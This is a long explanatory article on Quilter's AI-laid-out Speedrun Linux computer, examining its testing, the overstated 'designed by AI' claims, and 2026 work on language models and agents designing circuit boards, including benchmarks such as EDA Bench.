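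SlashGear adds YouTube, the office program LibreOffice and a game called AngryBots to the list. Quilter later described a system that had a full desktop and two browsers, ran Doom and Quake, and could join Google Meet calls, which was Nesterenko's original requirement. The problems it reports were in software. For example, the screen flickered because the desktop program wrongly treated the display controller and the graphics unit as two graphics cards. An update fixed the flicker, which could easily have looked like a wiring fault on a new board.

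Video calls needed more work. The processor is too slow to compress camera video in software, and the Chromium browser couldn't use the chip's dedicated video encoder until the team changed eight of the browser's source files. A call then used the camera, encoder, decoder, memory, network and audio together, which made it a good general test of the board.

Severe signal or power problems in the layout would have stopped this software from working, but Quilter goes too far when it argues that any such problem would have. The memory has 32 data lines, which together can carry 96 billion bits a second. If one bit in every million billion came out wrong, the computer would make an error about once every three hours at full traffic, and less often in normal use. An hour-long call would probably go without an error, and if one did occur, it might only change the colour of a pixel. Errors on the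 Ethernet link are also easy to miss, because the receiver discards damaged packets and the software sends them again. A memory test that runs all night and checks every value is much better than Doom at finding rare errors.

The workloads also left some of the board untested. The published recipe puts Linux on a removable SD card, so anyone who follows it tests the soldered storage much less than the first boot did. It also turns off sleep, so the system never has to power down and wake up again. Quilter says the computer streams audio over Bluetooth, but the team removed the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. The engineers may have used a USB adapter, or tested Bluetooth on NXP's kit, which can run the same firmware. Either way, the streaming isn't evidence about Speedrun's layout.

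Several SOMs and baseboards behaved alike during flashing, power-on and early boot. Quilter concludes that the design is correct and that the result isn't due to one lucky unit. That's reasonable for large faults, but Quilter doesn't give the number of units, and a handful can't rule out a moderate failure rate. If one unit in ten were bad, five units would still all be good 59 percent of the time.

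### How unusual a working first board is

Electronics Lab's *Engineer Designs a Computer in One Week With Quilter’s “Physics-Driven” AI* treats repeated respins as a normal part of making complex boards. The only figure for how often first boards work is Quilter's, at about 10 percent.

Those first boards include new circuits, where an engineer may have chosen the wrong part, connected the wrong pin or misread a data sheet. Speedrun used a proven circuit, and the practice boards had removed most of the other risks. A few remained, such as the faulty USB-C footprint, which could have stopped the flashing step if Sierra hadn't corrected it.

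Experienced designers can make mistakes in parts of the board they aren't worried about. Quilter profiles an engineer named Newberry, who needed a respin because he concentrated on the fast signals and neglected a slow interface. Speedrun's slow interfaces came from a tested schematic, although the software still had to route them correctly.

The practice boards had ruled out many other causes of failure, so if the SOM had failed, Quilter would have had good reason to blame the layout. That made Speedrun a better experiment, but it also made its success less surprising, because the chance of success was well above 10 percent.

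To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that layout faults and all other faults are independent and equally common. If 10 percent of boards work, about 32 percent are free of layout faults and about 32 percent are free of other faults, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. Two boards would both work 1 percent of the time if both kinds of fault were possible, but 10 percent of the time if only layout faults were. That figure would rise to 36 percent if 60 percent of boards were free of layout faults. The real figure for Speedrun may be higher, since the SOM kept NXP's placement and engineers had corrected both layouts.

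A board that boots perfectly may still need a respin because it gives off too much radio interference or overheats in its case. If Quilter's research counted such boards as failures, Speedrun hasn't yet met the same standard.

### The tests still to do

Quilter named six kinds of test that remained after bring-up. The right-hand column gives examples of problems that each could find:

| Remaining test | Possible problems |
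|---|---|
| PCIe connection and data rate | Reflections or poor matching on a link faster than the memory lines |
| Longer tests of heat and power | Hot spots, or supplies that sag after hours of heavy use |
| Radio interference | Emissions above legal limits, for example from a signal that crosses a gap in the ground sheet |
| Signal margin | Connections that work on the bench but have little to spare |
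| Long-run reliability | Rare data errors, cracked capacitors or weak solder joints |
| Larger batches | Units that fail because of ordinary variation in copper and parts |

The biggest functional gap in the reported tests is PCIe, a fast connection for cards such as solid-state drives. On this processor, PCIe carries up to 5 billion bits a second on one differential pair in each direction, and the signals have to cross the connector between the two boards. Quilter's project page lists an M.2 slot that supports PCIe, but in November 2026 it still didn't include PCIe among the things the computer had run.

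A product would need to pass all six tests, but a demonstration computer doesn't. Quilter still gave the same list in September 2026, nine months after the announcement. By December Quilter had extended the blog series from five parts to seven, so it may have reported on some of these tests since then.

Outside coverage has added little about the hardware. SlashGear pointed out that all the performance and testing data came from Quilter. In May 2026 Max Maxfield wrote in EE Journal that the computer "boots, runs a browser, and behaves exactly as a single-board computer should", quoting *AI Autonomously Designs a Working Computer*, a blog post by the board maker AtlasPCBEngineering that gives no measurements of its own. The post also calls AI layout "production-ready" for moderately complex boards. Speedrun can't support that conclusion without results for heat, interference and reliability.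 Quilter has published the design files, so an independent laboratory could order the boards and run the tests itself.

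## The announcement and the claim that AI designed a computer

Reporters had to rely mostly on Quilter's own account, and Quilter had described the project in different ways. On 7 November 2025, Quilter wrote on its blog that it was "just re-doing an existing design". On 9 December, it published technical articles with "AI-Designed Computer" in their titles, in which it explained that the circuit was NXP's. The press release about "the world's first computer designed by artificial intelligence" followed the next morning.

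Quilter partly corrects that phrase in the next sentence of I-Connect007's copy of the release, where it says an engineer "completed the layout", starting from a schematic. But the release doesn't mention who drew the schematic. It describes the computer as based around NXP's processor, which would be true of any product that contains the chip.

### How the wording spread

VentureBeat published its interview, *Quilter's AI just designed an 843‑part Linux computer* (Nuñez, 2025), the same day. PCD&F ran a reworded version of the release, *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week*. Tom's Hardware had covered the project by 16 December, when the technology forum Slashdot quoted the opening of its article in *Dual-PCB Linux Computer With 843 Components Designed By AI*. TechRadar then drew on the Tom's Hardware coverage. All About Circuits published *For the First Time,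 AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026) on 14 January, and SlashGear covered the story for a general audience.

| Source | Description of the project | Origin of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| I-Connect007 (the release) | "the world's first computer designed by artificial intelligence" | A schematic, author not mentioned |
| PCD&F | An AI tool "lays out" a computer design | A schematic, author not mentioned |
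| VentureBeat | AI "designed a fully functional Linux computer" | Based on NXP's reference platform |
| Tom's Hardware | AI "facilitated the design" | Not mentioned |
| TechRadar | "built entirely with AI assistance" | Not mentioned |
| Nijhawan | "AI Designs a Computer" | An imported schematic |
| SlashGear | "the first computer designed by AI" | A human engineer drew the schematic and chose the parts |

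The broadest claim, that AI designed a computer, therefore appeared on the first day, and most outlets repeated it. Nijhawan and SlashGear did so even though both explained that the software started from a schematic.

Some outlets also exaggerated the story in new ways. Tech Edition's *AI designs a Linux computer with 843 parts in a single week* described the machine as "conceived, designed, and assembled" in that week. SlashGear wrote that it went from concept to running computer in less than a week, although NXP had worked out the concept years before. TechRadar credited the AI with the cleanup, the one stage for which Quilter's engineers had timed their own work. Tom's Hardware described a week of AI processing "augmented by 38.5 hours of human expert assistance", which suggests that the engineers played a supporting role.

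The more technical reports had errors too. Quilter's engineers had grouped the parts, and one of them had drawn part of the SOM's fanout by hand, but according to Nijhawan the platform did the grouping and the escape routing automatically. SlashGear was right that a person had defined the circuit, but its account gives the impression that this happened during the project.

One commenter on 3DTested's copy of the Tom's Hardware article, *AI-designed Linux computer with 843 components boots on first attempt*, complained that it wasn't clear whether the AI had done the schematic as well as the board.

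Quilter itself later moved towards the narrower wording. Its firmware article of 6 April 2026 has "AI-Laid-out Computer" in the title, but in the same article Quilter also refers to "boards that Quilter designed".

### What the 98 percent measures

Quilter claimed in the release that its software had completed 98 percent of "the placement, routing, and physics validation" in 27 hours. The technical articles support this figure only for routing, where the software reached 98.4 percent on the baseboard and 98.7 percent on the SOM. Quilter's project page also lists 98 percent as routing completion, and VentureBeat reported it as "routing coverage".

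The 98 percent figure is wrong for placement. Ninety-eight percent of 843 parts would be about 826, but the software placed a little over 500. People kept NXP's positions for every part on the SOM.

It's hard to say what 98 percent of physics validation means, and the release doesn't specify which checks it counted. A program can run every check it has on a layout that fails half of them, or on one that passes them all and still doesn't work.

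The engineers spent 38.5 hours on cleanup alone, or 9 percent of the 428 hours that designers quoted for a manual layout. If 98 percent of the connections amounted to 98 percent of the work, they would have needed only about 9 hours. The saving is still large, but it leaves people with more than four times as much work as the release suggests. The release probably applies a sound routing figure to everything the product does. PCD&F reprinted the sentence unchanged, despite its careful headline.

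Quilter's release also promised that weekly cycles would let one engineer produce 52 designs a year, where a whole team typically manages four. That figure is one layout for every week of the year, which leaves no time for designing the 52 circuits. An engineer could start the next layout while the factory builds the last one. But the easier Speedrun board took six days to make, so its test results would arrive too late to guide a layout begun that week. That weakens the promise of "rapid weekly experiments", because an engineer normally wants the result of one experiment before designing the next.

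### Designed by AI or with AI

The objection appeared quickly on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under whynotmaybe's post, *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt*. A user called nancyminusone asked what the software had been given to start with, and offered three possibilities:

1. A finished schematic with every part specified.
2. A rough diagram of the main blocks, with freedom to choose parts from a distributor's catalogue.
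3. A one-line request for a Linux board.

These are very different achievements, and "designed by AI" could describe any of them. Nancyminusone guessed the first. Another user, thomascountz, confirmed it by quoting Quilter's article on preparing the boards, and concluded that the tool had routed an existing schematic and "did not 'design' the computer". This slightly understates the software's role, since it also placed most of the baseboard's parts, but it's true that the software didn't design the circuit. A third user preferred "designed with AI, not by AI", and Hacker News later used "with" instead of "by" in the story's title.

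On Slashdot, several readers pointed out that engineers use reference designs all the time and chipmakers publish them for that purpose. One of them added that even copying a board can take a lot of effort, but said the only impressive thing about Speedrun was the time it saved. Another replied that the story was still a "lie by misdirection" because it implied a design from scratch.

The best argument for the word "designed" is that people who lay out circuit boards for a living call themselves PCB designers. The release uses the term this way for the people who quoted the 428 hours. Layout takes skill and judgement, and a bad layout can ruin a perfect circuit. So it's fair to say that Quilter's software did much of the design of two circuit boards.

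It doesn't follow that the software designed a computer. If Quilter had accepted one of those quotes and paid a person to do the job, that person would have laid out the boards for NXP's computer, and nobody would have announced that they had designed the computer. The same standard should apply to the software.

Quilter used a proven schematic so that if the board failed, the layout would be the likely cause. That made Speedrun a better test of layout, but it also makes the headline harder to justify, because Quilter chose not to test the circuit design.

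Quilter could have made the test even stronger. It had already built both boards from NXP's own layout, so it had human and AI versions of nearly the same circuit. Both versions boot, so a successful boot doesn't distinguish between them. Measuring memory margins, supply noise and radio emissions on each pair would have shown how the software's work compares with that of NXP's designers.

A fixed schematic also removes much of what makes product design difficult. One Slashdot commenter argued that engineering a new product is mostly finding out what you don't know. The marketing department changes its requests, a part turns out to be unsuitable, and a single discovery can set off an "avalanche" of changes and end in a respin. Speedrun had few such surprises. Fast layout should be especially useful when the circuit keeps changing, because the engineer can run the job again overnight. But a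 new layout would probably need its own cleanup, so a late change could add another week of manual work.

### Was it the first?

SlashGear called Speedrun the first computer designed by AI, but also mentioned near the top of the same article that AI had already helped design a CPU. At least two earlier projects had used AI to work out the logic, a part of hardware design that people did for Speedrun.

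In 2023 a team led by Hammond Pearce designed a small processor, QTcore-C1, by steering conversations with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* explains that GPT-4 wrote the Verilog, code that describes what a digital circuit does. Conventional software can turn such code into a physical chip layout. The design won a contest run by the chip platform Efabless in June 2023, and the prize included manufacturing. NYU's announcement reports a finished chip but no test results. It calls QTcore-C1 the first chip designed through conversations with a language model, a more careful claim than Quilter's.

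Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further the same year. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes how their software worked out a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a human-written description of the circuit. People had chosen the instruction set, the list of commands the processor had to carry out. The software took about five hours. The team had the chip manufactured, and it ran Linux and performed comparably to Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

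Quilter could reply that a processor isn't a whole computer, which also needs memory, storage, power supplies and a board to connect them. That's true, but the argument is awkward for Quilter because people designed Speedrun's processor, chose its memory and storage, and drew its power supplies. The software worked only on the board, and it shared that work with Quilter's engineers and the NXP designers whose placement it kept.

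Even for boards, the claim to be first is uncertain. NeuroRoute brought neural networks to commercial routing in 1995, and engineers may well have used it on parts of a computer. Quilter's project page makes a narrower claim, "The First Computer Designed by Physics-Driven AI". But "physics-driven AI" is Quilter's own label for its product, so this comes close to saying that Speedrun was the first computer made with Quilter. Speedrun may be the first Linux computer whose boards were laid out mostly by software trained with reinforcement learning, which would be a more useful claim and a respectable first.

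### Fadell and the compiler

The announcement was also the first public disclosure that Tony Fadell had invested in Quilter and was advising it. Fadell told VentureBeat that he had waited until there was "something you could hang your hat on". He had used the tool, asked his startups to try it, and sent Nesterenko emails with a dozen pages of detailed comments. So he knows the product well, though he stands to gain if it sells. He and Nesterenko spent a lot of time deciding how much control to leave to engineers, and chose to let them step in at any stage or hand over the whole job. Fadell expects AI to move on to schematics eventually, which indicates that Quilter's software wasn't drawing them in 2025.

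Nesterenko called Speedrun "the compiler moment for hardware". Fadell explained the comparison by recalling that programmers used to write in assembly, a language for writing a processor's individual instructions. When compilers arrived, many programmers didn't trust them and insisted on optimising the code by hand. Today very few people write assembly. Quilter predicts on its project page that within five years, manual board design will feel like compiling code by hand.

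The comparison with a compiler works well for the division of labour. In both cases a person describes what they want and a program fills in the many details. Early users can also accept a result that's worse than an expert's if it comes much sooner. Speedrun's SOM needed finer copper than NXP's designers had used, much as a compiler's output might need a faster processor than hand-written code.

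The comparison with compilers works less well for trust. If a program adds up four whole numbers by repeating one step four times, a compiler may replace the loop with four separate additions, a trick that Fadell remembers engineers insisting on doing themselves. Both versions give the same total for any four numbers, and the compiler's author can establish this once, by reasoning, for every program that will use the trick. Compilers have bugs, but there is an exact standard for what counts as one.

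A layout program can meet an equally exact standard for connections, since another program can compare the copper with the schematic. But a board also depends on where its capacitors sit, when its signals arrive and which materials the factory uses, and a list of connections doesn't specify any of these. Timing is part of whether a board design is correct, because data that arrives a little late on the memory lines may be wrong, while most software is still correct if its answer is slightly late.

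Quilter more or less concedes this in its April article, which argues that running real software is what validates the hardware. That physical test is slow. A programmer who doubts a compiler can try it on thousands of programs in a day, while each new board takes about a week to make and costs money. Engineers will therefore need much longer to build the kind of trust that programmers have in compilers.

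Also, a compiler normally translates the whole program or stops with an error. Quilter's software left roughly 70 of 5,141 pins unconnected, or about one in 73, and programmers would not accept a compiler that left that share of the instructions for someone else to write.

Fadell made a better comparison in the press release, between Quilter and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Cursor drafts code that a programmer then reads, corrects and tests, which is much closer to what happened on Speedrun.

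## Language models begin to design working boards, 2026

In December 2025 Nesterenko told VentureBeat that "language models don't apply to us because this is not a language problem". Such models learn to predict text, and in his view they had no training data for drawing a board. Eleven months later Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published three working electronic devices for which Claude had designed the circuits and boards and written the software. The devices contradict Nesterenko's general claim, but they were probably much easier to lay out than Speedrun's processor board, so he may still be right about very dense boards.

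### How an agent designs a board

A language model on its own only produces text. To design a board, it works as an agent, meaning a surrounding program runs other software on the model's instructions, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. KiCad suits this because it stores schematics and boards as text files and can run its checks without anyone using the graphical interface.

For the small temperature board from the first section, an agent would start with the sensor's datasheet, which gives the pins and the recommended capacitor. It would write the schematic and run an electrical rule check (ERC), a test for mistakes such as unconnected pins. Then it would place each part and draw the traces itself or call a router such as FreeRouting. The DRC returns a list of errors with their locations. If the list includes a 4-mil gap where the rule requires 6, the agent moves a trace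 by 2 mils and runs the check again. It continues until the list is empty or it reaches a limit on attempts.

The software company Copperhead shows a sample session on its home page, *Cursor for circuit boards*. A user asks for a USB-C power input on a small device. The agent lists the 41 existing nets, finds none for USB power, and adds the connector and two 5.1-kilohm resistors, which signal to a charger that it should supply power. The design then passes the electrical rules check. If the agent had mistakenly written 51 kilohms, the design would still have passed, because the check doesn't cover resistor values, but the charger would probably have supplied no power.

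So the agent has to get such details from the datasheet. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws schematics but doesn't do layout. The system turns every page of a datasheet into an image, gives the model up to 45 pages at a time along with their text, and merges the resulting summaries. If it can't read the datasheet, it reports the part as unavailable, so the model can choose a different part instead of guessing the wiring. A second agent then reviews whether the circuit plausibly does what the user asked. The team relies on this review because many microcontrollers and sensors have no simulation model.

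### The GPT-6 Astra demonstration and Quilter's reply

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 with a video of it laying out a board in KiCad. The model used the program's graphical interface, as a person would. According to Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), the run took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, which OpenAI condensed to 15 seconds. As on Speedrun, the model started from a finished schematic, then placed the parts and routed the copper. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB".

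Posch (2026) recalls in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* that Hackaday tried language models on circuit boards in 2024 and concluded that people might as well do everything by hand. The video therefore showed progress. But "manufacturable" only means that a factory could make the board, and OpenAI published no layout benchmark with the video.

In its reply, published on 8 September, Quilter called the demonstration the strongest result any lab had shown in operating electronics software, but argued that language models were still poorly suited to layout. Quilter sells a competing product, but some of its arguments are good.

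Quilter objects that an agent which places all the parts and then routes them repeats the old autorouters' mistake of treating placement as finished. That's a fair criticism of a three-minute run, but an agent can go back and move a part when a route fails. Quilter also quotes its engineer Fayaz Rahman saying that the router is "very sequential" and can't backtrack. Rahman seems to be describing Quilter's own router, so this is an odd argument against agents, which can delete a trace and draw it again. Quilter's stronger argument is that reinforcement learning can teach a network how an early decision affects a connection hundreds of steps later. An agent without that training has to discover the problem during the job.

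The shortage of training data is a more serious problem. Few professional boards are public, and there are very few complete public histories of a board's mistakes and fixes. Quilter's software practises on generated problems instead, and Quilter now confirms that some of these come from designs uploaded by free users. An agent can make up for some of the missing data because KiCad's design rule check reports broken geometry rules within seconds. The agent gets no such quick feedback on faults the check misses, such as a high-speed trace that crosses a gap in the ground plane.

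Quilter also cites GeoGramBench, a geometry test. All 19 models tested scored below 50 percent on its hardest problems. Those models were older than Astra, and Anthropic's November results show that this part of the reply soon became outdated.

Finally, Quilter argues that a model writing a board file doesn't calculate what the circuit will do. The model could call a physics solver, but it would then have to turn the result into changes to the layout. Suppose the solver gives an impedance of 62 ohms for a trace that should have 50. The remedy is to widen the trace, but on a crowded board the model must first find room, perhaps by moving several neighbours.

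Quilter's preferred example is AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems when the previous best had solved 10. It pairs a neural network that suggests steps with an exact program that checks them. The neural network was a language model trained on 100 million artificial examples, so AlphaGeometry is weak evidence that language models are the wrong tool, though it is good evidence for giving a model a strict checker.

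Engineers on KiCad's forum who had tried such tools held more moderate views. One called them "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". Several thought the solution was to give the model better tools to call.

### Anthropic's three devices

Anthropic had started testing Claude on basic circuits a little over a year before its November study. With Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and manufactures boards, it trained Claude on simple tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. Nasheed Ur Rehman of Diode writes that the aim was to build tools and guardrails good enough for customers' real hardware, which goes into test stands, planes and robots.

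Language models of that time couldn't reliably lay out a board, according to Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (9 November 2026). Rhodes writes in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (2026) that they put supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes turned connectors the wrong way.

For the new study, Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. The speakerphone was to be a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna made from the board's copper. Claude wrote the specification, chose the parts and drew the schematic. It then laid out the board, designed a case for a 3D printer and wrote the firmware.

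The antenna is harder to design than it sounds because its dimensions and the copper around it determine the frequency at which it works best. Ground copper placed too close can ruin the Bluetooth range without breaking an ordinary spacing rule.

Claude routed the hub's USB and Ethernet connections first, one differential pair at a time, choosing paths and gaps to keep the signals synchronized. It left less critical traces until later. Altium recommends a similar order to users of its autorouter. Claude went back and redrew connections that crossed.

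Claude also changed a circuit to make its layout easier. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that on the speakerphone it moved some signals to other pins of a chip, which freed space in a congested area. Moving signals can also remove crossings, such as the one between the data and clock traces on the temperature board. Many microcontrollers let a signal use any of several pins, and on such a chip a designer can swap the two signals in the schematic and the firmware so that their traces no longer cross. Quilter's software could not make such changes on Speedrun because the engineers wanted to keep NXP's schematic.

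Human engineers assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware, following Claude's directions. All three devices worked without fixes to their circuitry, though their cases or firmware may have been changed. Such changes cost much less than changing a board's copper traces.

| Stage | Speedrun | Anthropic's devices |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nesterenko | People made a request; Claude wrote the specification |
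| Parts and schematic | NXP, with substitutions by Quilter's engineers | Claude |
| Placement | Software for a little over 500 of 843 parts; people for the rest | Claude |
| Routing | Software for about 98.6% of pins; engineers for the rest | Claude |
| Revision of the layout | Engineers, 38.5 hours | Claude |
| Firmware | Existing Linux software, adapted by Quilter | Claude |
| Assembly | Sierra Circuits | Engineers, directed by Claude |
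| First boards | Worked | All three worked |

Claude handled far more of the design stages, but Speedrun's layout was probably much harder. A speakerphone almost certainly has far fewer than 843 parts. The fast connections that Anthropic describes on the hub also leave the designer more freedom than Speedrun's memory does. An Ethernet link has two or four pairs, which a designer can route one after another. Speedrun's memory has 32 data lines, plus lines for addresses and commands, in a space about 5 mm across, so lengthening one line leaves less room for the others.

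The speakerphone has worked through weeks of use. Anthropic doesn't know how long the devices will last or whether they would pass commercial certification, which for a Bluetooth product includes limits on radio emissions. Quilter hasn't reported emissions tests for Speedrun either.

Anthropic makes Claude, and Diode sells boards designed with AI, so both benefit from a good result. Some outside evidence comes from *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026), in which Svensson asked the model for a synthesizer module that could play several notes at once. Claude spent about half an hour on the design, the software and some pictures. Svensson had previously needed several evenings for simpler boards.

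Svensson bought the parts from four suppliers, measured them because their documentation was incomplete, and had the board revised slightly before ordering it from JLCPCB. The finished module worked and cost about $200 in total, but its knobs are so close together that it is awkward to play. "I guess Claude doesn't have fingers", Svensson writes. No rule check would have caught the problem. Svensson calls the project not particularly advanced, since a ready-made processor module performs most of its functions.

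### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often a model succeeds than working devices, which show only what it can do at least once. In 2026, however, benchmarks covered different parts of the job. EEBench tests circuit design and comes from atopile, which makes a code-based tool for designing boards in KiCad. King and colleagues' 20 tasks also stop at the schematic. *OmniLayout* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests placement. *EDA Bench* (2026) requires a complete board. PCB Gym is an internal layout test whose results EconoTimes reported with Anthropic's study.

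| Test | Task | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Circuits, no layout | GPT-6 Astra, September | 69.3% |
| pcbGPT | Schematics | Best model tested, 2026 | 90% at first attempt |
| OmniLayout | Placement | Models available by July | Substantial limitations |
| PCB Gym | Placement and routing | Claude Fable 5 | 25% |
| PCB Gym | Placement and routing | Claude Fable 5.2, November | 69% |
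| EDA Bench | Complete boards | GPT-5.5, May | 4.58% |

Posch discussed Astra's EEBench score in an article about the layout video, and Quilter was right to warn that the score doesn't measure layout. EEBench has 13 tasks in analogue and digital circuit design, which it grades by simulation. Technical performance makes up 65 percent of the score and the cost of the parts 35 percent. If the score is a simple weighted sum, a circuit with full technical marks and a cost score of 40 percent gets 79, while one with a technical score of 80 percent and full cost marks gets 87. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a circuit works better. Astra's result has a margin of 10 points either way, and Posch puts Claude Opus 5 in roughly the same range.

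On pcbGPT's tasks, the best model's first attempt was correct for every basic and easy circuit, 91 percent of the time for medium ones and 72 percent for hard ones. With five attempts, it produced at least one correct schematic for every task. That helps a user who can recognise the correct one, and King and colleagues still want an expert to review the result.

OmniLayout contains 1,681 industrial-grade boards and more than 77,000 placement problems. The models must fit parts inside the board's outline, leave room for routing and preserve the connections in the schematic. Lu and colleagues found weaknesses in all three. One task also lets the model call outside tools, which is closer to how agents work in practice.

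### Why EDA Bench scores were so low

EDA Bench is the closest of these tests to designing a whole board. Its 35 tasks come from public hardware projects and range from a USB-C connector board to large carriers for computer modules. The agent receives a written prompt and a copy of KiCad, and must produce a complete board design. The grader reads the circuit from the copper layout, finds the external connectors, applies simulated signals and checks the outputs. The circuit can differ from the original if it behaves the same way at the connectors.

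Each task gets a score s_i between 0 and 1, and the overall score is

S = Σ w_i × s_i / Σ w_i

where the weight w_i rises from 1 for the easiest boards to 5 for the hardest. The grader also caps the score of a board with a serious fault. A board with traces too thin to make, for example, can get no more than 0.35 in one of the control tests, however well its connections match. All 35 original boards scored 1, and versions with essential circuitry or connections removed scored 0.15 at most, so the grader can at least tell a good board from a badly broken one.

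The results date from 6 May 2026, and all of these agents could search the web:

| Model and effort setting | Boards the grader could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 31 of 35 | 1.24% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 35 of 35 | 2.79% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 11 of 35 | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 21 of 35 | 4.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 1 of 35 | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0 of 35 | 0% |

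At medium effort, GPT-5.5 produced a readable board every time, but almost none of them worked. *EDA Bench*, the version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, concludes that a plausible board does not necessarily work. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the small differences between settings mean little.

At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.75 percent on the four medium tasks, but the published averages imply only about 1.5 percent on the seven easier ones, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores. A simple connector board has little on it besides its connectors, so it could lose nearly all its points if a few pins are in the wrong order. Some of the failures may therefore be small mistakes that an engineer could fix quickly.

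Web access may have inflated the scores, because an agent could find the original project and adapt it. The OpenAI models tested without web access scored zero and produced no board the grader could read. They may have struggled with KiCad's file format as much as with electronics.

These tests predate Astra and Fable 5.2. The PCB Gym score nearly tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which suggests that such results go out of date quickly. But Fable 5.2's 69 percent score on that internal test can't show how it would do on EDA Bench, which simulates the finished board to check whether it works.

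### Agents, engines or both

For a dense board with fast memory, the public evidence still favours a specialised engine. Speedrun's SOM has about 3,100 pins and memory that runs at full speed, and no device designed by a language model is known to be comparable. Quilter's software can also compare many complete layouts, whereas an agent typically works on one. Quilter argues, correctly, that running a thousand agents wouldn't help without a good way to rank their boards. But anyone can add such a ranking, and physics checks work the same way however a layout was produced.

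An agent now looks more useful than a layout engine for a simpler board, especially a new one. A layout engine needs a finished schematic, so somebody has to choose the parts and draw it first. An agent can also carry a late change through the whole design. If a part goes out of stock, the agent can pick another, read the new datasheet, correct the schematic and firmware, and repair the layout.

The two approaches can also be combined. Before Quilter's software could start on Speedrun, engineers had to match capacitors to chips, set impedance targets, mark high-current nets and group related parts. Most of that work involves reading schematics and datasheets, which even Quilter lists among the strengths of language models. An agent could prepare the job, send it to a layout engine and inspect the results, then change the schematic where the engine could not finish the routing.

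Quilter's objection to tool use is weaker when the tool is a layout engine. Quilter argues that an agent with physics solvers still has to search for a layout and turn numbers into geometry, the tasks models are worst at, but a layout engine does both. Quilter says this would make the model "an orchestrator at best", though that may not matter to a customer who wants a working board.

Speed would limit this arrangement. The chosen baseboard layout took about 27 hours to compute, so five rounds of changes would take more than five and a half days. An agent might try its early ideas with a faster router and save the slower engine for the last one or two rounds. Engineers would still have to review the result. Posch points out that a quick prototype is very different from a product, which has to handle unusual conditions and pass independent checks before a production run.

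Speedrun could provide a direct comparison, because Quilter has published the files it gave its software. A laboratory could give the same files to a language model, with and without a layout engine, and record how many hours of cleanup each layout needed. It would have to block the model's web access, since the finished boards are available from the same page.
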